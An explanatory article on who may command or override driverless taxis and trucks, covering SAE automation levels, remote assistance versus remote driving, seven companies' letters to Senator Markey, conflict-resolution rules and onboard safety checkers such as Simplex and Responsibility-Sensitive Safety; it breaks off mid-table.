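# Who can override a self-driving vehicle: human intervention and machine vetoes in autonomous fleets

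## The driving task and the people and systems that can interrupt it

A driverless taxi carries passengers with software driving and nobody at the wheel. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the best-known fleet, and its competitors also employ people in remote centres to help when the software meets a situation it cannot resolve. The software, these remote workers, the passengers and the authorities share power over the car. How they share it becomes visible when a taxi stops and cannot easily go on, for example because a delivery truck blocks its lane in a narrow street. Waymo (2024) illustrates a similar case. Its software normally keeps off private driveways, but guidance from a remote worker helped the car make more room than it otherwise would have, so that a truck could get through.

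At least eight parties could change what the stopped taxi does next. The planner, the software that picks a manoeuvre and a path, could make the taxi wait or go round the truck through the oncoming lane. An onboard checker, separate software in the same car, could reject that path because a cyclist is coming. A remote assistant could look through the cameras and tell the system that the truck is parked and will not move off. A remote driver, if the company has one, could steer the taxi past the truck from a desk. The passenger could demand a stop and get out. A police officer could wave the car back. The fleet operator could give the taxi another destination or keep all its cars out of the street, and a regulator could restrict where the fleet runs.

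### What the driving system is responsible for

The engineering society SAE International supplies the usual vocabulary for classifying these powers in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. It divides driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort involves deciding whether, when and where to go. Tactical effort involves manoeuvres, such as deciding to overtake, and operational effort involves split-second corrections to steering and speed. The driving task is the real-time tactical and operational part, which consists of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights, signals and horn. A fleet operator who sends a taxi to a new destination therefore does not take over any of the driving task.

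A driving system performs this task only within its operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its developer built it for. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. SAE Level 3 and 4 systems must prevent anyone from engaging them outside their domain, so software can block a human command before the trip begins. A system can still get stuck inside its domain, as in another SAE example where a car cannot get past unannounced roadworks.

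The scale runs from Level 0, which has no automation, to Level 5, which has automation without a restricted domain. Levels 2 to 4 matter most here because responsibility passes from the person to the system within that range.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Response when the system cannot continue | When the user asks to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | System lets go at once |
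| 3 | System | System | A person who stands ready | System lets go at once |
| 4 | System | System | System | System may delay |

At Level 2 the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3 the person may stop supervising but has to respond when the system issues an alert. Anyone inside a Level 4 car is a passenger while the system is engaged. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) places Waymo's robotaxis at this level. As the last column of the table shows, a Level 4 system may keep control when a person asks for it, for example because the car is in a tight curve or in a fast convoy with gaps too small for a human driver.

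A vehicle's automation level describes what its driving system is designed to do. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International says no set of tests can conclusively verify it. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 with a safety driver on board, but a system that sometimes relies on a remote person to respond when it can no longer drive is Level 3, even if the car is empty. A company that describes its taxis as Level 4 is therefore claiming that they can reach a safe stop without help from remote staff.

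That safe stop is the minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop in its lane, pull out of traffic or drive back to a depot, depending on what has failed and where. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022) notes that the term can mean either the best stop that this driving system can attain or the stop that one should expect given the road and the rest of the vehicle, whatever the driving system's own limits. Under the first meaning, a system that can only stop in its lane reaches a minimal risk condition every time it does so, even beside an empty shoulder.

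A self-driving taxi waiting behind a truck in traffic is still driving normally. It enters a minimal risk condition only if the system cuts the trip short and brings the car to a stable stop. Because the definition refers to the risk of a crash, a car can meet it while blocking a fire engine.

### Advice, override and veto

Advice gives the driving system information or a suggestion but leaves the driving to it. In SAE International's example, a Level 4 car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. The same instruction would be an override if the software could not decline it.

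An override replaces what the system is doing or is about to do. A person can override a car without driving it. For example, a passenger who pulls an emergency stop lever overrides the planned trip, even though the software still does the braking and may choose where to stop. A veto blocks a proposed action without supplying a new plan. If the onboard checker rejects a taxi's proposed path around a truck, the taxi stays where it is until something else produces an acceptable path.

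Under German law, a human and a self-driving car's software can each veto the other, as Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*. When a Level 4 car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must go to a minimal risk condition and inform a human "technical supervisor". The supervisor may release a manoeuvre that the car offers, withhold the release, or suggest another manoeuvre. The car must then verify any manoeuvre the supervisor approves and can refuse it if it might endanger someone. If the two disagree, the car stays where it is, which is a reasonable default in a quiet street but a bad one on a railway crossing.

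It is less certain that the software's half of such an arrangement works in practice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistance as advice that the driving system can use or reject, but the system can reject bad advice only if it recognises that the advice is bad. After Senator Edward Markey questioned seven operators in 2026, his office reported that every company said its system would ignore dangerous advice, and that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim.

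### Where assistance ends and remote driving begins

SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by who performs the driving task. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere responds to an event by providing information or advice so that a driverless car can continue when its system meets something it cannot manage. The advice may include a new path around a construction site, but the system still does all of the driving. In remote driving, a person performs part or all of the driving task in real time and has authority to overrule the system's steering and speed. Even someone in the back seat can be a remote driver if they can operate the car from there. A police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign is not a remote driver, because the officer only creates conditions to which the system responds.

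Others draw the boundary elsewhere or word it differently. The industry consortium AVSC defines assistance as guidance "without direct control of the vehicle". BSI (2023), the British standards body, ties remote driving to safety-critical intervention in how the vehicle drives, which could include some decisions that SAE International would count as advice. SAE also includes sounding the horn in the driving task, so on a literal reading a remote worker who only sounds the horn is driving. Shi and colleagues mention a proposed third category, "remote intervention", for actions like this and for ordering a safe stop. But GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal in a UN working group that uses the same phrase for tactical support while the system still performs the entire driving task. When comparing two companies' procedures, it is therefore more useful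 to look at what the remote person's input does than at what the company calls it.

Shi and colleagues divide the driving software into three stages and classify human input by the stage at which the car processes it. At the sense stage, the software locates the car, identifies the objects around it and predicts how they will move. At the plan stage, it chooses a behaviour (such as waiting or overtaking), then a path without collisions, then a speed for each part of that path. At the act stage, a controller follows the plan by operating the steering, throttle and brakes. Human input that the car processes only at the sense or plan stage is remote assistance. If the car processes it at the act stage, the person is driving.

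The scheme sorts the kinds of help that Waymo describes for the blocked lane. An assistant who marks a lane as closed intervenes at the sense stage, by changing the system's picture of the road. A request to use a particular lane, or a proposed path past the truck, enters at the plan stage. Turning the front wheels directly would enter at the act stage. The equipment a remote worker uses does not establish whether the worker is driving or assisting. Shi and colleagues imagine a remote worker with a steering wheel and pedals whose car has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle. If the worker steers straight ahead and the software treats this only as a sign that the object is harmless, then does its own driving, the worker has given assistance.

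Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University for more than 25 years, argues in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that this line is the wrong one for safety. Koopman asks instead whether the remote person's decision can hurt someone. Assistants may have to interpret a traffic light, decide whether a shape is a person, or judge whether a car can move after a crash that may have involved a pedestrian. In January 2024 a Waymo car went through a red light after a remote worker, who was not steering it, gave an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car. No injuries were reported.

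Koopman is right about the harm, and the three-stage account helps explain how it can happen. The software can check a path proposed by an assistant against sensor data. But when an assistant tells the system that a light is green or that an object is harmless, the input changes the information that later stages use to check their plans, so a dangerous manoeuvre may pass every check that relies on it. Shi and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. An assistant who declares an area drivable may cause the system to disregard an object it had already detected, and if that takes the car outside its operating domain, they hold that the assistant must keep watching. The label "assistance" correctly identifies who executes the driving, but it is weak evidence that the car will catch a person's error.

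Remote drivers do not always have final control either. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) describes "shared control", in which the car evaluates a remote driver's inputs and can override them with emergency braking to avoid a collision. The person remains a remote driver rather than an assistant. SAE International excludes such momentary interventions from driving automation because they do not change the driver's role.

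### Different evidence at different moments

In all of these arrangements, the underlying difficulty is that the parties act on different information and get it at different times. The car's sensors measure the current distance and speed of the cyclist beside the truck. A remote assistant may understand the scene better, but sees it through cameras and a network and usually joins partway through. Waymo's assistants, for example, do not watch the cars continuously. Waymo cites a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres as part of its case that the service is safe. At 30 mph, a car covers about two metres in that time and about four in a round trip with the same delay each way, not counting the assistant's thinking time. For a stationary taxi, the network delay is trivial and the thinking time matters more, because the cyclist can move while the assistant is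 still working out what the truck is doing.

Hans and Walter add that assistance can begin only after the system has stopped the car, whereas a remote driver can take over while it is moving. Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving, and their comparison favours that product, but the point about timing matters for any design that relies on advice. Even a person who understands the scene may lack the power to act on it. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a separate American team at Waymo that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle.

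People in the street may have information that neither the car nor the remote centre has. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a Waymo taxi picking up a passenger reportedly blocked an ambulance during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. A paramedic there would know at once why the car had to move. The fleet operator can see patterns that can't be detected from any single car. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, some robotaxis blocked others. Stanford CIS observed that clearing such a jam might mean freeing particular cars first, which is hard if each car and each request for help is handled separately.

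No fixed ranking of people and software works in every case. If the software always prevails, a taxi stays behind an empty bag that a person could identify in seconds. If the person always prevails, the car enters a junction on red when a tired or hurried assistant misreads the light. The two decisions also require different evidence, since the first depends on what an object is and the second on whether the way is clear at that moment. A designer has to decide separately for each command who can refuse whom, based on the information each has when the command arrives.

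## Deciding who may command the vehicle and who may refuse

A designer can record these decisions in an authority table, which lists every command a vehicle can receive, who may give it, who may refuse it and under what conditions. The table should have a row for each command rather than each job title, because a "remote assistant" at one company can only answer queries from the car, while one at another can also restart the car's systems, unlock its doors and drive it.

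Each row needs five entries. The entry for who may start a command should specify whether that person can act without a request from the car or only after it asks for help. The entry for who may refuse should name a person or a piece of software and specify when the check happens, since a path that was clear when an assistant drew it may have a cyclist on it when the car sets off. The speed limit should include both the highest speed at which the command may begin and the highest speed it may produce. Preconditions cover the state of the car, the connection and the person's training. The log should show who was driving at each moment and what each person sent.

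### What seven companies allow

In February and March 2026, seven American companies answered Senator Markey's questions about their remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. The senator's office published it with the other six letters, and the table below draws on all seven. "Not stated" means only that the letters do not include the information. Waymo, for example, withheld its "specific system boundaries" as confidential.

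| Command | Who may start it | Who may refuse it | Speed limit | Preconditions | What is logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | Remote assistant, after the car requests help | The car; not stated at Tesla | Not stated | Waymo: assistant holds certification for that type of request | Waymo: every interaction. Aurora: the session, under the assistant's user ID |
| Approve a plan | May Mobility, Motional: assistant, after the car proposes a plan | The assistant, then the car | Not stated; Motional's cars are usually stationary or very slow | May Mobility: command is authorised and has not expired | Motional: the interaction |
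| Suggest a path | Assistant at May Mobility, Motional, Waymo, Zoox and Tesla | The car; not stated at Tesla | Not stated | The car has requested help (at Tesla, the car or a rider) | May Mobility: every proposal, in the vehicle log. Zoox: every input |
| Nudge | Waymo: senior response team. Tesla: remote operator | Not stated for this command | Waymo: 2 mph. Tesla: "low-speed" | Waymo: car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. Both: short distance | Both: every remote action |
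| Stop | The car itself. Motional: also the assistant, in limited circumstances | Motional: the car decides how to stop safely | Not stated | Motional: for example, an emergency scene | Motional: the interaction |
| Drive | Tesla only: remote operator | The car can withhold access; refusal of single inputs not stated | Begins at 2 mph or less; maximum 10 mph | Other actions exhausted; good connection; healthy systems | Every remote action |
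| Reboot | Tesla: remote operator | Not stated | Not stated | Good connection; healthy systems | Every remote action |
| Unlock | Tesla: remote operator | Not stated | Not stated | Good connection; healthy systems | Every remote action |

Six of the companies rely on remote assistance, and their procedures differ slightly. At Motional, the car stops, sends a description of the situation and proposes a plan. The assistant approves it or suggests an alternative, such as two consecutive lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area, and the car checks its surroundings again when it moves. May Mobility's assistants can approve a proposal that goes beyond the car's pre-approved driving behaviour, but the software can still reject, adjust or delay the manoeuvre. If an Aurora truck gets no reply, it should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

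Waymo's staff mostly answer questions from its cars. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones, and a company statement in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention* adds that the questions are often multiple choice. Employees can use only the tools they are certified for, and they cannot change those permissions. Waymo's letter also describes a filmed case in which an assistant suggested a path but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist who would soon be in that path. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make room, the assistant proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did.

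One Waymo command doesn't fit this pattern well. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a member of the company's senior Event Response Team can prompt it to roll forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used this tool outside training, and it has since had fewer occasions to do so. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), the company had run on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, but stopped in all of them in November 2026 after California banned its cars from the state's freeways.

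Tesla gives its remote staff much more power. They can nudge the car forward or back, lock and unlock its doors, reboot its systems, change its destination and, as a last resort, drive it. They may take direct control only at 2 mph or less, and once the driving system has granted access, they can drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a field technician.

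Setting Tesla's rules out in a table shows that two of them are unclear. Tesla's letter sets a 2 mph starting limit but also requires that direct input begin only when the vehicle is stationary, so the real limit could be 2 mph or zero. Tesla also requires a check that the vehicle's systems are healthy before the car accepts any command, but an operator would want to reboot the vehicle when its systems are not healthy. Tesla presumably has an exception for this, and its own table should include it.

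Tesla's public account changed within weeks. Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* quotes Lars Moravy, the company's vice president of vehicle engineering, telling senators in February that the controls for "go, stop, steer" were in a core layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle". Moravy was talking about security, which may explain the wording. Tesla's "drive" row in the table would be empty based on that testimony alone, and its entry comes from the letter of March 26.

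That row has become more important since Tesla put its Cybercab into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. A police officer or technician beside a stuck Cybercab therefore can't get in and drive it with conventional controls, which leaves more to the remote operator.

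In the "stop" row, only Motional mentions a remote person directing a car to stop. This is probably because an emergency stop is useful only to someone who is already watching, and most of these assistants join when the car requests them. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* distinguishes the roles by who has to notice the problem. A supervisor watches continuously and must intervene unprompted, while a "decider" responds when the automation requests a decision. Giving deciders a remote stop button does not make them supervisors, since they may not be watching when the car needs to stop.

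### Six claims of refusal and one safety envelope

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, finds that every company claims its system ignores dangerous advice, but quotes only Zoox and Waymo in support. The letters confirm that six companies make this claim, though some state it more strongly than others.

Zoox makes the broadest claim, that its robotaxi "would not act upon" guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk, even if an assistant's picture of the street is out of date. Aurora says its system would not accept an unsafe recommendation, and Nuro says its system is "designed to override" risky inputs. May Mobility requires its software to validate every suggestion. Waymo designed its system to refuse unsafe paths and tests this with each software release. Motional is the most exact. It says its car will not proceed if it *detects*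 a safety risk, such as an object in the planned path, and the other companies' claims also depend on detection. Detection evidently failed in Austin in January 2026, when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

Tesla makes no such claim in its letter. It describes a "safety envelope" around remote commands, made up of a stationary start, limits on speed and acceleration, and checks on the connection and the vehicle's systems. A refusal like Zoox's depends on checking the command against the street. Tesla's envelope restricts when a command can take effect and how forcefully, so an operator with a perfect connection to a stationary car in working order could meet every condition and still steer into a fence. Tesla comes closest to describing a refusal when it says that the system grants access and that some functions may be unavailable depending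 on the vehicle's situation. Its cars may well brake for obstacles while a person drives them remotely, but Tesla doesn't say so in the letter. Markey's staff also corresponded with several companies after receiving the letters, but the report's notes cite no such exchange with Tesla. "Every company" should therefore read "six of the seven".

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) uses Tesla's crash reports to describe three collisions under remote control. In July 2025 an operator drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In May a third was getting a car out of a dead-end road in Houston when it struck a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. All three speeds are within the 10 mph maximum, though the first two collisions happened before the letter, when Tesla may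 have had other limits.

A low speed limit still has some value. The Houston crash damaged property but hurt nobody, and a crash is more likely to end that way at low speed. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at Tesla's 10 mph limit carries 25 times the energy of the same car at Waymo's 2 mph limit.

By November 2026, the number of Tesla crashes with a remote operator driving had reached five, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. Motorhead found no mention of a remote operator driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021. This is weak evidence that remote advice is safer than remote driving, because neither company lets its remote staff drive, and a crash caused by bad advice would not be reported as remote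 driving. A crash rate for Tesla's remote operators cannot be calculated because the company does not disclose how often they intervene.

The reports show why the log needs an entry for who was driving. In two of the five, Tesla did not mark a remote operator in the driver field, so only the written account shows that one was driving. In all five, Tesla recorded its own driving system as "verified engaged". An investigator who sorted the reports by those fields would have attributed some human errors to the software.

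### When two commands conflict

The table does not specify what the car does when two people with permission give conflicting commands, or when a person wants it to go and the software refuses. There are three simple rules for resolving these conflicts, but each fails in a situation that fleets have encountered.

A "latest wins" rule can override a stop command that still applies, even though the newest command usually rests on the newest information. Suppose a police officer at a junction holds up a hand and the car stops. Seconds later, the traffic light turns green, or an assistant who has not noticed the officer reports that the way is clear. Under this rule, the car drives into the junction. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 for faults that included failing to stay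 stopped for police hand signals. The recall does not establish that Waymo's software followed a "latest wins" rule, but the rule would produce the same behaviour.

The rule's second weakness is that the last command to arrive may not be the last one decided on. An assistant's "go" can be based on a view of the street from several seconds earlier and reach the car after a newer "stop". May Mobility's system partly addresses this by blocking expired commands. Stamping each command with the time of the images the person relied on would be better still, because the car could then compare how old the images behind each command are.

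A "most senior wins" rule fails when the highest-ranking person has the poorest view. Seniority shows who is accountable for a decision, and often who has the most training, but not who can best see what is around the car. The fence crash of July 2025 began when Tesla's driving system would not go forward and the safety monitor in the car asked for help. The remote operator, the last step in Tesla's escalation procedure, then overrode the stationary system. Tesla has not explained why the system stayed put, and the system may not have detected the fence at all. The monitor could presumably see the kerb better than an operator looking through the car's cameras. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places that monitor behind the wheel.

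The seemingly cautious rule "most restrictive wins", under which any party's "stop" overrides any other party's "go", works only when standing still is safe. A car stopped partly in a lane of fast traffic is in danger because it isn't moving, and Waymo built its 2 mph tool for this situation. If any uncertainty in the software could cancel the tool's command, the tool would be useless when someone needed it. The rule also works badly when other people are in danger. Axios reported that the taxi at the Austin shooting stayed put until an officer got in and drove it away. According to a Waymo account quoted by Stanford CIS, cars waiting for confirmation from remote staff added to the gridlock during the San Francisco power failure.

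Settling precedence separately for each pair of commands is more promising. The eight commands in the table make 28 pairs, plus eight cases in which two people give the same command with different content, so a team can go through them by hand. An officer's "stop", for instance, could stand until the officer releases it or an authorised person confirms that the officer has left, and neither a green light nor an ordinary assistant could cancel it. A command to move could require both a person's approval and a fresh check by the car, and lapse within seconds if the car has not acted. For clearing a live lane, the designer could let the car refuse only if a person or vehicle is in its immediate path, and compensate by restricting it to a very low speed and a fixed steering angle. These rules would need testing against each other, since an officer may signal "stop" to a car that is halfway out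 of a fast lane.

### Whether deciding a manoeuvre is driving

Tesla's remote operators clearly drive at times. People disagree about whether other companies' remote staff are also driving, since they never touch the controls but their advice can decide whether a car enters a junction. The answer affects who may hold the job and who is to blame after a crash.

Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, approaches the question through a thought experiment about a streetcar that follows a fixed track. A person on board has an accelerator and a brake but no steering wheel, mistakes a red light for a green one, and causes a crash. That person is clearly a driver. Koopman then changes the arrangement step by step:

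1. The person moves to a remote centre with a video feed.
2. Two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
3. Software handles most traffic lights, while the person watches and corrects it.
4. When the software is unsure, it displays the question "Is this light green or red?"
5. The software improves until nobody needs to watch, and the person connects only when the question appears.
6. The answer goes into a machine-learning system, which will almost certainly move the vehicle if the answer is green.
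7. The company renames the operator an "assistant" and changes nothing else.

Koopman finds no step at which the person obviously stops being a driver, apart from the company saying so at the end. In Koopman's view, anyone whose advice is very likely to change a vehicle's behaviour in a way that affects safety is in effect a remote driver and owes other road users a duty of care. Whether the person counts as a driver matters after a crash, because a victim can sue a careless driver, and through the driver an employer, for negligence. If only a machine was driving, the victim has to bring a product liability case, which Koopman describes as more expensive and harder to win.

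Before this essay appeared, Waymo had said that its driving system performs the driving task throughout, including while it waits for an answer, and that the assistant is never responsible for avoiding collisions. Waymo's letter adds that the system sometimes requests context even when it could confidently proceed, and that it resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone replies. In 2025, an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, examined whether the staff's activities counted as remote assistance or remote driving, and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best practice. But the auditor used the industry's definition, which Koopman rejects.

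Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, takes Waymo's side and compares the work to air traffic control, since the staff guide the car without steering it. The comparison describes the work fairly but does little to remove responsibility, because a controller who clears an aircraft onto an occupied runway has made a dangerous mistake even without flying it.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman criticizes the wording of Waymo's Senate testimony. The company told the committee that the vehicle is "always in charge" of the driving task and that human guidance is "just one additional input". Koopman replies that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it, and that an accelerator pedal in a modern car is also one computer input among many. The SAE definition supports Koopman because it counts watching as part of the driving task, and someone who identifies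 the colour of a traffic light for the car is doing some of that watching.

The streetcar argument proves less than Koopman wants it to, though. Small changes can add up to a large one even if no single step looks decisive, and an important change does come at step 5, when the person stops watching. From then on, nobody can blame them for failing to notice a pedestrian who had nothing to do with the question they were asked. Koopman's suggestion that a Waymo car might count as Level 2 while it awaits help is also unconvincing, because an assistant who answers one question and disconnects is not supervising the car. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2025) goes further and would probably call all current remote assistance that involves vehicle motion "driving", which would put a person who ticks a multiple-choice box in the same category as one who steers.

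Despite these objections, whoever answers the car's question is still responsible for the answer. In some cases the answer arrives in time and the car acts on it, even though, as Waymo points out, the car usually resolves its own question. Koopman makes this argument using the category of "decider", a person who is responsible for a particular decision but not for the whole drive. This category suits an authority table better than "driver" or "assistant" because each row can then assign responsibility for a specific command.

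It also changes the "answer a question" row. A car that asks about the colour of a traffic light cannot check the reply, but it can still refuse to enter the junction because a moped is crossing. The designer should therefore enter "the car, on crossing traffic only" under who may refuse, and add another safeguard in case the assistant misjudges the colour.

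## Building a machine veto

When an authority table lists "the car" as the party that may refuse a command, developers have to build an onboard checker, which is software that receives a path from the planner or a remote assistant and determines whether the car may follow it. Many ordinary cars already have a basic version in automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when the driver is about to hit something and has not reacted.

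### From a proposed path to a refusal

Suppose a taxi is waiting behind a delivery truck and its planner proposes to pass it using the oncoming lane. The proposed path is a series of positions with a time for each, so it fixes the car's speed as well as its route. The checker uses the latest measurements of everything near the car to predict where each road user could be during the next few seconds. It compares the path with these predictions, moment by moment, and tests it against limits such as a minimum distance from a cyclist, the edge of the drivable surface and the sharpest turn the tyres can hold. If the path passes, the car follows it. Otherwise, the checker can adjust the path, for example by lowering the speed so that the cyclist gets through first, or reject it and trigger a fallback, which might mean staying behind the truck.

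*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) expresses the version without trimming as a single rule, which in simpler notation is:

$$c = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } p \text{ belongs to } A \\ f & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the command the car carries out at a given moment, and $p$ is the command the planner proposes. The set $A$ contains the admissible commands, those whose predicted results all stay within the limits. The fallback $f$ in this framework is to keep to the lane and slow down. The framework also rejects commands that are safe in themselves but would leave the vehicle unable to complete its trip. A robotaxi could use this test, since a path can avoid every collision and still end somewhere the car can't get out of.

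A checker can also trim an unsafe command, replacing it with the closest permitted one, as the guard in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) does. If the planner's command already obeys the rules, the guard changes nothing. Trimming keeps a car moving where a rejection would stop it, but the car may follow a path that nobody chose. For example, an assistant who suggests a quick pass round the truck might get a slow one that leaves the taxi in the oncoming lane for longer. It would be sensible to specify in the authority table which commands the checker may trim and which it may only accept or reject.

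The checker also has to keep testing after the car sets off. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a design for software that plans its way out of difficult situations, uses a full check before a manoeuvre begins and lighter checks while it is under way. A new hazard or a stalled manoeuvre can make the car brake or plan again. If no path passes the full check, the car brakes without the assurance that an approved path would have. Other designs probably share this weakness, because the car has to do something even when the checker has rejected every path, and braking can cause harm in a fast lane or on a railway crossing.

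### Why the checker should be simple and separate

Engineers had a design for this problem before self-driving cars, called the Simplex architecture, which *Savvy* (2024) summarises. It runs a complex controller that performs well in parallel with a simpler one that engineers have strong reasons to trust. The complex controller drives until it is about to violate a safety limit, and then a supervisor switches to the simple one. The switching logic is difficult to build because it trades performance against safety. The car drives slowly under the simple controller for much of the day if the supervisor switches too early, but the simple controller may be unable to prevent an accident if it switches too late.

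In the doer/checker pattern, one component, the doer, proposes what the car should do, and another, the checker, only approves or rejects the proposal. Designers often add a third component, a fallback, to drive the car after a rejection.

Both patterns work because judging a path is easier than finding one. A planner has to search a huge number of possible manoeuvres for one that is legal, comfortable and quick, while a checker only has to test the manoeuvre the planner proposes. The checker's code can therefore be short enough for engineers to examine thoroughly. The company can then change the planner every few weeks without rebuilding its whole safety argument, provided that the checker catches the planner's dangerous errors.

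*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) shows how BMW applied this idea to its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In the paper's simplified version, one channel does the ordinary driving and aims for comfort. Three other channels, one using radar, one a camera and one lidar (which measures distance with laser light), each track the objects ahead and request emergency braking if the car gets too close for its speed. The car brakes when at least two of the three request it, so safety does not depend on the comfort channel. Werling and colleagues assume that the distance checks and the voting work exactly as specified, because they are so simple, and look for the remaining uncertainty in the sensors.

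An example with invented numbers shows how much testing this can save. Suppose engineers record 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, and the three sensors miss zero, one and two of them. The estimated chances of a miss are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, since even a sensor with a perfect record might fail next time. The voting system misses a pedestrian only if at least two sensors do. If the sensors fail independently, the probability of that is about 1.1 in 100,000. To show the same reliability by testing the whole car, BMW would need about 100,000 successful stops without a failure. In another example, where a stopped vehicle juts into the lane, the target is one failure in two million encounters, and no company could stage that many trials on a test track.

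The calculation depends heavily on the failures being independent. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, uses a similar arrangement for questions without a yes-or-no answer, such as where the lane is. A "primary" system gives an answer, a "guardian" checks it, and a "fallback" supplies another if the guardian rejects the first. Mobileye states that if each part fails independently with a probability of at most $\epsilon$, the combined error is of order $\epsilon^2$. At least two of the three parts must fail at once, and there are three possible pairs, so the probability is at most about $3\epsilon^2$. If each part fails once in 1,000 cases, the combination fails at most about three times in a million.

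Now suppose that low sun disables all three parts once in every 10,000 cases. The combination then fails at least that often, which is over 30 times the earlier figure, no matter how reliable each part is otherwise. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that shared failures in sensing, models or timing can invalidate both the permission to act and the fallback. In the simplest case, a checker uses the planner's list of nearby objects. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, the planner will propose a path through the pedestrian and the checker will approve it.

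A checker that runs on a separate computer is only partly independent of the planner. It also needs its own sensors, or at least its own way of interpreting the shared sensor data, and it should not depend on the planner's clock or power supply. Engineers should test the checker both alone and together with the planner, because testing each one separately can miss a failure they share.

### A formula for a safe following distance

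The best-known set of rules for a checker is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye as a mathematical version of the legal duty of care, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, but other vehicles can still hit the car, for example when it is boxed in on a motorway. The rules cover hitting someone from behind, reckless cutting in, right of way, limited visibility, and the duty to avoid a crash when the car can do so without causing another.

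The rule about hitting someone from behind is the easiest to write down. The worst case is that the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, may even be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes. The smallest safe gap is:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{front}}} \right]_+$$

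- $d_{\min}$ is the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car.
- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- $\rho$ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the most that the rear car might accelerate during the response time.
- $a_{\text{rear}}$ is the least braking that the rear car will then apply.
- $a_{\text{front}}$ is the hardest braking that the rule allows for in the front car.
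- $[\;]_+$ means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while it responds. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last is the front car's braking distance, which gives the rear car extra room.

Take two cars travelling at 15 m/s, or about 34 mph. The rear car responds in 0.5 seconds, might accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². The safe gap is:

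$$d_{\min} = 7.5 + 0.25 + \frac{16^2}{8} - \frac{15^2}{16} = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 - 14.06 \approx 25.7 \text{ m}$$

If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the third term falls from 32 to 21.33 and the safe gap shrinks to about 15.0 metres. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

| Assumption | Safe gap | Time to cover the gap at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
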